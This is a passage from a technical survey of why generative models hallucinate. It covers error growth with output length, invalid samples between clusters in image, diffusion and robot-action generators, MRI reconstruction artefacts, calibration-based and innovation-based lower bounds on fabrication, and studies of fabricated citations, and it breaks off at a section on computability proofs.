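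Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator can keep its error within a constant factor of the best candidate's, whatever the length of the text, by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences and limiting the influence of any single one. This is impractical for large model classes, because the estimator must compare each candidate with whichever other one does best against it. They also prove that for any method that works token by token, there are cases in which the factor grows at least in proportion to the length n. They acknowledge that the best candidate's squared distance in those cases is only 2^(−n), so even n times as much is negligible for long texts.

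A better practical algorithm may not stop the error factor from growing with length either. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor for a simple family of linear models. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, but it still grows with length.

### Measurements of error against length

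Longer answers are more likely to contain errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports hallucinations in 27 percent of the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 85 percent of the longest fifth. A constant error rate per token would produce this difference if the longest responses were about six times as long as the shortest.

*HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports answer lengths, which allow a rough check of the formula. The hallucination rate was 35 percent for answers of 173 to 413 characters and 97 percent for those of at least 1,881. A constant rate per character, fitted to the middle of the first range, predicts at least 93 percent for the longer answers. The shortest answers do not fit, because their rate was 59 percent, which the researchers attribute to one model with short outputs. The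 data also mix several models and types of question.

Even a perfect fit would show only that longer answers offer more chances to err. It would not show that one error causes the next, as Ross and Bagnell describe. A model may also write more because it lacks the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods did, but this correlation cannot show whether length adds chances to err or reflects a missing answer.

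An experiment with models that describe images gives better evidence about why longer responses contain more hallucinations. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, or supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, which the number of tokens already written cannot explain. The models may start to hallucinate when they run out of easily visible details to describe.

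Training can also change the relationship between output length and error. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) further trained an image-describing model by rewarding consistency between its answers. The trained model hallucinated less at 80 percent of the maximum response length than the original did at 40 percent. The error rate per token is therefore not fixed by writing one token at a time.

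### Consequences for the rate claim

LeCun's formula does not establish the rate claim. It converts an error rate per token, e, into a failure rate per text, but it sets no limit on how low e can go. If better training can keep reducing e, it can also keep reducing the failure rate at any given length.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove lower bounds that grow with length, but these concern distance from the source in specially constructed cases, and a model can be far from the source without producing falsehoods. One participant in the forum debate similarly pointed out that any fixed KL divergence per token makes long generated texts exponentially less probable, under the distribution of human writing, than typical human texts. Another replied that what matters is whether the text makes sense, which it can do without closely matching any human original.

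The error rate also depends on whether one counts texts or claims. If 1 percent of claims are false, independently of one another, 63 percent of texts with 100 claims contain at least one falsehood. A longer text is less likely to be flawless, but its individual claims are no less reliable. A lower bound on the share of false claims therefore has to be based on something other than length, such as the facts missing from the training sample.

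## Image and action generators that fill the gaps between real examples, 2018 to 2026

Images and robot movements vary continuously, but the valid ones often fall into separate clusters. A hand can have five fingers or, rarely, six, but not five and a half. A generator whose output changes smoothly cannot jump from one cluster to another, so it also produces some invalid outputs in between. This sets a lower bound on the rate of invalid outputs, and the bound does not depend on output length or on facts missing from the sample. Two results from 2018 had already shown other ways a model can fit its training images and still be misleading.

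### Likelihoods of unfamiliar images

A model that gives every image a probability density can give unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones, so rejecting low-density inputs can fail to screen out unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One model had an average log loss of 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the average house-number photograph was about 3,300 bits more likely under the model than the average new CIFAR-10 photograph.

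Two other types of model behaved the same way, and the effect also appeared with other pairs of datasets, such as clothing and handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

Part of the explanation is that the density at a point differs from the probability of drawing a sample near it. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every draw lies about 55 units away from it. A model can therefore assign a high density to an image even if it would almost never generate anything like it. For a simplified class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

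Later researchers proposed scores that correct the likelihood for image complexity. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reported a distribution mismatch in the house-number dataset, but the mismatch cannot explain the result with clothing and digits. Raw density is a poor guide to when a model should decline, although an adjusted score may work.

### Invented features in medical images

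*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) studied programs that convert one type of brain scan into another, including CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. CycleGAN needs only a collection of each type of scan, not matching pairs.

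Half of the source scans showed tumours. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0 to 100 percent in eleven steps, trained three kinds of model at each step, and tested all 33 models on 300 held-out scans. They used an automatic classifier with 80 percent accuracy, instead of a doctor, to judge whether the translated scans showed tumours. The classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's translations as showing a tumour as the share of target scans with tumours increased.

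CycleGAN's training rewarded outputs that matched the target distribution. If half the source scans contain tumours and none of the target scans do, a translator can match that distribution perfectly only by erasing the tumours, which makes its output wrong for half the patients. Closeness in total variation distance does not prevent this, because the training compared collections of images rather than each scan with its correct translation. A simpler method that minimized pixel error on matched pairs was the least affected, though it failed on tumours when its training data contained none. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a similar penalty for errors in regions that experts have marked.

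Features can also be missing from the measurements. A fast MRI scan takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so some different images produce identical measurements. Suppose this is true of a brain with a small lesion and the same brain without it. A reconstruction program that always returns the same image for the same measurements must then be wrong in at least one of the two cases. If the two true images are a distance D apart, the program's error on at least one of them is D/2 or more.

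In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) analysed the case in which two different images produce nearly identical measurements. A program that reconstructs both images accurately must react strongly to tiny changes in its input, so noise can make a detail appear or vanish. Of 100 random noise patterns they added to the input of one MRI network, the worst produced a false dark area. They also proved that every pattern sufficiently close to a harmful one does similar damage.

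*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an upper limit on the size of invented details. The limit is the greatest distance between any two realistic images that could have produced the same measurement, and it holds if the program's output is realistic and consistent with the measurement. The paper also proves that a program will invent small details if it is too insensitive to noise, or if the reconstructions it offers for one measurement are too alike. These limits depend on the scanner and the range of realistic images, so a better network cannot remove them.

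A program can avoid the second condition by returning widely varying reconstructions, which would also let the doctor see that the measurement doesn't settle the question. A doctor who sees only a single sharp image gets no such warning. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of accelerated MRI in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for lesions, which other scans of the same patients ruled out.

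### How much probability a smooth generator puts in the gap

Many image generators use a neural network g to turn random Gaussian noise z into an output g(z). Suppose z is a single number and the real data form two clusters separated by a gap of width W. Let L be the greatest slope of g, so that changing z by 1 changes the output by at most L. To cross the gap, the output must change by W, so z must change by at least W/L. Every value of z along that stretch gives an output in the gap.

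If W/L = 0.1 and the generator produces the two clusters equally often, the stretch lies in the middle of the bell curve, from −0.05 to 0.05. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x,

P(gap) ≥ Φ(0.05) − Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.04

About 4 percent of the samples are therefore invalid, no matter how much data the generator learned from. To bring that share below 0.1 percent, the stretch must be shorter than 0.0025, so the slope L must be at least about 400 times the gap W.

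The bound is lower when the clusters are unequal, because the crossing can occur where noise values are rare. If the smaller cluster gets only 1 percent of the samples, about 0.3 percent must fall in the gap. A generator that ignores the smaller cluster need not put any samples in the gap. As with learners that may decline to answer, avoiding errors this way reduces coverage.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved the general form. For noise and outputs of any dimension, if the generator gives a set of outputs probability a, then the outputs within a distance r of that set have probability at least

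Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/L)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the example above, their result for two separate clusters guarantees a total variation distance of at least 2 percent from the real data. That is half of what the direct calculation gives, and they acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

A generator needs a far steeper slope to match the data exactly than to keep the gap nearly empty. For two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, Salmona and colleagues show that an exact match requires a slope of at least σ·exp(D²/8σ²). At D = 10σ, that is about 270,000σ.

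They also trained several kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from two such clusters. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data and reconstruct it, put many samples between the clusters. A GAN had a steeper slope and put fewer samples there, but it lost parts of the clusters. When they capped its slope at 1, a common way to stabilize training, it produced only one cluster. Diffusion models did much better, probably because they apply their network many times. Ten steps that each double the distance between two points multiply that distance by 1,024, although no single step is steep.

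### Mode interpolation in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. During training, its network receives real images with noise added and learns to predict the noise. This amounts to learning the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. At each step of generation, the model uses the score to move the sample towards regions where real images are common.

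Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three clusters, or modes, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without added noise, the true score jumps from about −190 at 1.49 to about +190 at 1.51, which would push almost any sample near the midpoint to one side. The network learned a smoother curve with weaker values around the midpoint, so some of the 100 million numbers it generated stayed between the clusters, where the training data had none.

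When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the true score instead, none landed in the gaps, which is strong evidence that the smoothing caused the in-between samples. They also found that these samples became rarer with more training data and when the clusters were further apart. The bound from the previous subsection rises as the gap widens if the slope is fixed, but here the samples became rarer, which suggests that these models are not held to a fixed slope limit.

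The evidence for images is less direct. A model trained on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon repeated a shape in about 5 percent of the pictures it generated. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated some hands with missing or extra fingers. Nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so the researchers could not repeat the decisive test, and mode interpolation remains a plausible explanation for the finger errors.

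In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the smoothness of the learned score. Their three clusters had centres at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A sample counted as invalid if it was more than six standard deviations from every centre, so the gaps between clusters were only 0.08 wide. Penalizing large network weights (regularization) and shrinking the training set each made the learned score smoother and put more samples in the gaps.

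They also proved a proposition about leakage. At a distance δ from the real data, the model's density is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − Kδ²/2)

where C is the model's lowest density on the data, S is the largest size of the learned score nearby, and K limits how quickly that score can change. The proof follows the log density along a straight line away from the data. The score is the slope of the log density, so a limited score allows only a limited fall.

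The proposition does not establish that a smoother score causes more leakage, although Bhosale and colleagues read it that way. S already limits the slope along the whole line, so the log density falls by at most Sδ and the term with K is unnecessary. A smaller lower bound also would not show that the actual leakage had shrunk. The guarantee can be tiny too, since with S = 200 and δ = 0.1 the first term alone allows the density to fall to about two billionths of C. The argument that smoothness causes leakage therefore depends on the experiments.

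Their remedy adds a training penalty for scores that are too smooth, applied most strongly to the last steps of generation. For a model that works directly on pixels, it changed the share of invalid images as follows:

| Images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% |

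Each figure comes from only 600 images, and the starting rate for hands is 11 percent in another of their comparisons. The improvement was smallest for chess, where validity depends on rules such as one king per side. An image can break such a rule even when each piece looks right. More data also helped. The unmodified model's error rate on shapes was 90 percent with a quarter of the training set and 29.5 percent with all of it.

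### Robot movements

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and generate a robot's movements, often from Gaussian noise. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must get past a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can go left or right, but a path between the two runs into the island. If the movement depends continuously on the noise and the model can produce both routes, some noise values must produce a movement into the island. Soh and Lim prove that these values have positive probability.

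They also bound the rate. Suppose that a gap of at least W separates each pair of clusters of valid movements, and that the model gives cluster i probability pᵢ. Then

P(invalid) ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/(2L)) − pᵢ]

with a small deduction if the slope limit L holds only for typical noise values. For W/L = 0.1, two equally likely clusters again give 4 percent, and ten give about 9 percent. In Soh and Lim's simulations, invalid movements likewise became more common as the number of clusters or the ratio of gap to slope increased. L is the slope of the entire generation process, however, which may be very large in a model with many steps. The guaranteed rate may then be small.

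Tasks that need precision are difficult even when the valid movements form a single cluster. To put a peg in a hole, a robot must choose from a very thin set of movements. If the tolerance shrinks tenfold in three directions, the volume of that set shrinks a thousandfold, and the model must concentrate its probability a thousand times more densely to succeed as often. It can squeeze a large region of noise into a small region of movements, or send many separate regions of noise to the same place. Squeezing is easier over many steps, since the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

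### Filters and discrete choices

The gap bound applies only to a continuous generator with a limited slope that covers valid outputs in separate clusters. The simplest way to avoid the bound is to make a discrete choice first. A program can pick a cluster at random and then use a separate smooth generator for that cluster, which leaves the gap empty. Soh and Lim recommend a similar design for robots, in which a planner picks "left" or "right" before another component generates the movement, though the planner can still choose badly. Language models make a discrete choice at every token, so the bound does not directly apply to them.

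*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) adds a discrete choice to diffusion. At each step, a classifier picks the cluster that the unfinished image most resembles, and the model moves the image towards that cluster. This reduced invalid images by 73 to 74 percent on two sets of shapes and by 45 percent on hands. The designer must decide which clusters to keep apart, because some interpolation is useful, such as generating a hand with an intermediate skin tone.

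Sharpening the score everywhere is a cruder method. In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) used it to reduce pictures with repeated shapes from 6.0 to 2.1 percent, but blank pictures, which are at least easy to recognize as failures, rose from 1.3 to 5.3 percent. The share of good pictures hardly changed.

A filter can instead discard bad samples after generation. Aithal and colleagues noticed that for samples in a gap, the model's prediction of the finished output keeps fluctuating late in the process. In their synthetic tests, discarding the samples that fluctuated most removed about 95 percent of the invalid ones and kept at least 95 percent of the valid ones. For images of hands, it removed 80 percent of the invalid samples and kept 81 percent of the valid ones. Triaridis and colleagues had much less success with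 the same filter. Discarding 10 percent of the images reduced the number of invalid ones by only 9 to 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent for discarding images at random. They generated images in 25 steps, which may have given the filter too few predictions to measure fluctuation well.

An external checker can work without such internal signals. If it wrongly accepts an invalid robot plan at most once in 1,000 tries, a planner that executes the first accepted plan and allows up to ten attempts will execute an invalid plan at most 1 percent of the time, by Soh and Lim's bound. Allowing up to 100 attempts raises that limit to 10 percent.

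None of this establishes the confidence claim. A picture of a six-fingered hand is not a claim that anyone has six fingers, and the fluctuations show that a model can contain a usable sign of trouble that does not appear in the finished picture. An invented lesion is more like a confident false statement, because a doctor reads the scan as a record of a particular patient. But a convincing lesion need not lie in a gap between real examples. It may look exactly like the lesions in real scans even though the patient does not have it. Similarly, a wrong birthday such as "3 July" is still a valid date, so measuring its distance from real dates would not reveal the error.

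## Calibrated language models and facts seen only once, 2023 to 2026

Good's singleton rate estimates how often facts missing from the training sample, such as unrecorded birthdays, come up in the source. Kalai and Vempala used that estimate to derive a lower bound on how often a model fabricates facts, in a paper released in 2023 and presented in 2024 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. The bound applies to models that are nearly calibrated, under a definition they gave for programs that generate statements.

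### Arbitrary facts in a random world

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from what other people ate. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get this right without having seen it.

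The analysis assumes a long but finite list of plausible statements, most of them false. A source distribution p is drawn at random from a collection of possible distributions. The statements that p can produce are the facts, and the rest are false. A learning algorithm trains on n independent documents from p, each containing at most one fact and no errors, and outputs a model g that generates statements without a prompt. The setting is deliberately idealized so that bad data cannot explain any fabrication.

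The source has to be random because, for any fixed source, some program has the right facts built in. The theorem holds for every algorithm, with high probability over the choice of source and sample.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that R, the ratio of facts to falsehoods, is small. For example, R is tiny for statements about what someone ate for lunch on Tuesday, because one is true and thousands of others are false.

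Their most important assumption is regularity. Given the training sample, every unseen statement must have the same probability of being true and the same expected frequency in the source. This holds if, for example, 1,000 facts are picked at random from the list and assigned frequencies in a random order.

Actual lunches are less regular, because once the sample contains Alexa Wilkins's lunch for Tuesday, every other lunch for her that day is false. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a version of their result in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and up to r times as frequent. People who eat the same thing every day are a bigger problem, because a model can learn their habits and correctly guess lunches it has never seen, which would make r very large. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less if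 facts followed such patterns.

### Calibration for a program that generates statements

Kalai and Vempala work with the probability of a whole statement, added up over all the ways of wording it, because calibrated probabilities for single tokens are not enough for their theorem. Trigram models have calibrated token probabilities, but they mostly produce gibberish, so they rarely state a false fact clearly enough for anyone to notice.

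Put all the statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group. Then replace the source's probabilities within each group by their average. The model is calibrated if its own probabilities equal these averages, and its miscalibration is the total variation distance between the two. This comes to

miscalibration = ½ Σ |g(B) − p(B)|

where the sum runs over the groups B. Suppose a model has two groups and gives them 30 and 70 percent of its probability, while the source gives them 25 and 75 percent. The miscalibration is then 0.05. The theorem also allows broader groups, of statements with similar probabilities.

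A model that picks uniformly from the whole list puts every item in one group, so it is perfectly calibrated, but nearly all its output is false. An exact copy of the source is also perfectly calibrated and never produces a falsehood. The theorem implies that when many facts are missing from the sample, no algorithm can reliably find that copy.

### The bound and its proof

With probability at least 1 − δ,

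fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

For 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01, and the last two terms become 300R and about 6.2/√n. (The paper's introduction has 7/√n, which is slightly more cautious.) Take a training sample of one million facts with a singleton rate of 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.02 and one fact for every 100,000 falsehoods, so that R = 0.00001. Then

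fabrication rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.006 ≈ 0.17

At least 17 percent of the statements this model generates are false. If the miscalibration were 0.20, the theorem's lower bound would be about −0.01, and the theorem would not imply that any of the statements are false.

The proof has four steps:

1. The missing mass is at least the singleton rate minus the sampling term, or 0.194 in the example. Kalai and Vempala use sharper inequalities here than McAllester and Schapire did.
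2. Averaging within groups can move some of the source's probability from unseen facts to seen ones. It moves very little, because under regularity each unseen statement has only a minute expected share of the missing mass.
3. A model with low miscalibration must therefore give unseen statements nearly as much probability as the source does. In the example, that is at least 0.174, before subtracting the small loss from averaging.
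4. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. Each one is true with probability at most R, so on average no more than one in 100,000 of its unseen statements is true. The rest are fabrications.

The loss from averaging and the allowance for lucky guesses add up to at most 2R on average. By Markov's inequality, their sum exceeds 300R with probability at most 1/150. The sampling step fails with probability at most 1/300, so the probability that either happens is at most 1 percent.

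The result depends heavily on regularity. If some unseen statements are 100 times as likely to be true and 100 times as frequent as the average, the term 300R grows from 0.003 to 0.3, which cancels the bound in the example. A smaller R would restore the bound, and R shrinks quickly as statements become more detailed. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in expected frequency, the term 3R/δ is multiplied by n. In the example it becomes 3,000, and R would have to be about one in 100 billion to return it to 0.003.

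### How to fabricate less than the bound

Despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala write that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". In an abstract on Microsoft's website, they call hallucination "necessary", but only for models that satisfy the calibration condition.

The calibration condition matters because a model can avoid fabrication by being miscalibrated. A model that only repeats facts from its training sample never fabricates, but it gives no probability to unseen statements, while the source in the example gives them 0.20. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 0.20, which is just enough to remove the bound. A model that generates unseen statements 5 percent of the time instead of 20 percent has a miscalibration of about 0.15 and fabricates about 5 percent of the time. Each percentage point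 reduction in fabrication raises miscalibration by about 0.01.

Declining to state a fact also makes a model miscalibrated. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a text with no factual content never counts as a hallucination, so a model could avoid hallucinating by replacing its unseen statements with "actually never mind, I have no idea". But people seldom write this in ordinary documents, so a model that writes it 20 percent of the time is miscalibrated by about 0.20. The theorem thus supports the rate claim for calibrated models but not the confidence claim, since a model that is not calibrated may decline instead.

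Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound cannot be raised much if it is to hold for all nearly calibrated models. They describe an algorithm that outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise a random fact from the training sample. With a million training facts, its miscalibration is at most 0.007 with 99 percent probability, and its fabrication rate never exceeds the singleton rate. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but its fabrication rate is almost the lowest that the theorem permits. Other calibrated models can fabricate far more often, as the one that picks uniformly from the list does.

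### Whether training makes models calibrated

Low log loss does not by itself force a model to fabricate. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, and its log loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per document higher than the ordinary model's. That increase is very small for a long document, since 1,000 tokens have an entropy of about 1,700 nats at the 1.69 nats per token estimated in the scaling study.

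A more sensible change costs even less. Suppose a calibrated model generates unseen statements 20 percent of the time, and its developers reduce this to 1 percent by scaling up the probabilities of the training facts. The average loss rises by

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43 nats per document

But the change raises the loss, so training would tend to undo it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, made this argument precise for answers to questions. They proved that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the log loss. For instance, if a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, making it less confident on those questions lowers the loss. They also argue, plausibly, that pretraining finds such improvements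 whenever they are easy to learn, but they prove only weaker forms of this claim.

Their experiments mostly agree. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models further trained to follow instructions were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on maths problems.

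This is good evidence that pretraining produces a kind of calibration, but not quite the kind in the theorem. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in answers to given questions, whereas Kalai and Vempala's definition compares the probabilities of unprompted statements with their frequencies in the source, which are unknown for real text.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tries to avoid this problem by replacing the miscalibration term with one that compares the model with its training sample, group by group. As stated, the new bound cannot hold for every model. A model that picks uniformly from the facts in its sample gives those facts a total probability of 1, which is also their share of the sample, so the new term is zero. The formula then gives a lower bound on the fabrication rate that is close to the singleton rate, even though the model never fabricates. The bound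 fails because the groups depend on the sample used to check them. Checking them against fresh data from the source would avoid this.

### Book titles and other repeated facts

Kalai and Vempala extend the theorem to several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate and bound. They expect the rate to be high for lunches and low for books and articles, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. If the singleton rate in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.02 would be enough to cancel it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect models to invent references, except perhaps to works published in the last few days before the data was collected.

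Models still produced fabricated references. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's parameters must store much more than titles.

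Later measurements fit that suggestion, because models kept making mistakes about works that must have appeared many times in their training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears in the training data. The similarity between generated references and the real records rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. At about 90 citations, the model began to shift from making up plausible details to recalling the record, but it reproduced records almost word for word only above about 1,200. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reported near-verbatim recall at about 1,000 citations. Highly cited papers also tend to belong to popular fields, so repetition alone may not explain the correlation, but a single repeat is clearly not enough for these models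 to recall a record reliably.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked about 70,000 references from ten models and classed between 11 and 57 percent of them as invented, depending on the model. The rate was 74 percent for requests for "recent and influential" works and 55 percent for "seminal and foundational" ones. These rates are somewhat too high, because a later check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on psychiatric conditions and, according to Naser, found that 6 percent of the model's references on major depression were invented, compared with 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders.

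The rate was much lower in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, where the default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 7 percent of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, although fewer than half were correct in every detail. The prompts differed from those in the other studies, so the figures do not show a trend.

Evidence also suggests that models can recognize some of these inventions. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models who wrote the works they had cited. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works and the right authors for real ones. A system could run this check before showing a reference to the user, so it need not present such inventions with confidence.

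### Innovation in place of calibration

A badly calibrated model can still fabricate constantly, so giving up calibration is not enough to avoid fabrication. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) identify innovation as what a model has to give up instead. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Every fabrication is an innovation because the training data contains only facts.

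The converse is almost true as well. Let K be the largest number of facts that any possible source contains, and let |U| be the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

The proof uses the fact that each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. On average, then, at most that share of the model's innovations is true. Markov's inequality again limits the probability that the share is far above this bound. If K/|U| = 0.00001, then with 99 percent confidence, at least 99.9 percent of the model's innovations are false. A model that innovates 5 percent of the time would therefore fabricate at least 4.995 percent of the time.

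This bound does not depend on calibration. For example, a model might recite training facts 80 percent of the time and repeat one unseen statement the other 20 percent. Its miscalibration is about 0.20, so Kalai and Vempala's theorem guarantees nothing about its fabrication rate. But the unseen statement is almost certainly false, and the innovation bound puts the fabrication rate at 19.98 percent or more. A model that only recites training facts avoids both bounds because it never produces unseen statements.

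The size of the training sample, n, does not appear in Das and Srivastava's result either. They show that more data cannot eliminate fabrication in a model that keeps innovating at the same rate. Kalai and Vempala's bound might suggest otherwise, because under the same assumptions it has an error term that grows with n. More data can still help a calibrated model, because the missing mass shrinks and the model innovates less, but the remaining innovations are no more likely to be true.

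They also prove a bound that holds with higher confidence, namely with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate/(K + 1)

If a model spreads its innovations so that no unseen statement gets more than a share 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, then K true statements can account for at most K/(K + 1) of that rate. The rest goes to falsehoods. If some unseen statement gets a larger share, that statement is very probably false. With a million facts and an innovation rate of 5 percent, this argument guarantees only one fabrication in 20 million outputs, so it proves little more than that the fabrication rate is above zero.

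A factor of K + 1 also appears when Das and Srivastava convert their results back into bounds based on missing mass. For a calibrated model in a fully regular world, Kalai and Vempala's bound is therefore far stronger. But the innovation rate is easier to measure, because developers who have the training data can generate a sample of outputs and count how many are new without knowing anything about the source distribution.

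### New statements that are true

Language models often write sentences that are both new and true, which is hard to reconcile with a bound under which 99.9 percent of new statements are false. In July 2026, for example, a mathematician using Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

Part of the explanation is that this framework defines a statement as true if the source can produce it. As Das and Srivastava explain, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct. They also treat every string of words as a separate statement, so a new paraphrase of a known fact counts as an innovation. Kalai and Vempala avoid both problems by limiting their list to arbitrary facts and ignoring differences in wording. Das and Srivastava suggest counting only outputs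 that differ enough in meaning from everything in the training data.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true matters more, because it rules out inference from known facts to new ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for true discoveries, whatever the algorithm. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidates that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Each candidate is true with a probability between α and β. For the model's output on the frontier, they show that

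α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries/expected fabrications ≤ β/(1 − β)

If each candidate has a 20 to 50 percent chance of being true, the model produces one to four fabrications for each discovery. In the experiments on new materials, raising the singleton rate increased both fabrications and discoveries.

The frontier can greatly reduce the minimum fabrication rate. In the example with one million facts, the model generates unseen statements at least 17 percent of the time. If all of these are frontier candidates with at most a 50 percent chance of being true, the expected fabrication rate is at least 8.5 percent. If that chance can be as high as 90 percent, the minimum drops to 1.7 percent. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice. Without them, nobody can calculate a minimum rate for facts that a model can partly infer, so the rate claim is well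 supported only for arbitrary facts.

The trade-off between discoveries and fabrications also applies only to unchecked output. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample in algebra by calculation and discard it if it fails. Das and Srivastava similarly note that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps innovating. Letting a model look things up has a more limited effect in their framework. It adds the retrieved documents to what the model has seen, but the model can still go beyond them.

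Neither theorem includes prompts, which can raise or lower the fabrication rate. Kalai and Vempala observe that if a prompt already contains all the facts, the model need not supply any. If a prompt begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", there may be no true way to continue. In Naser's study, when the ten models received questions on the same topics without a request for references, none of their 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, real or invented. The singleton rate describes how often the source produces a rare fact, but users may ask for rare facts much more or less often. Kalai and colleagues added prompts to the theory in 2025.

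## Proofs that every computable model errs on some input, 2024 to 2026

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound applies only to arbitrary facts, but a separate group of proofs covers questions of every kind. These proofs come from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, and concern whether any program can be right on every input, however much data and computing time it has.

### The diagonal argument

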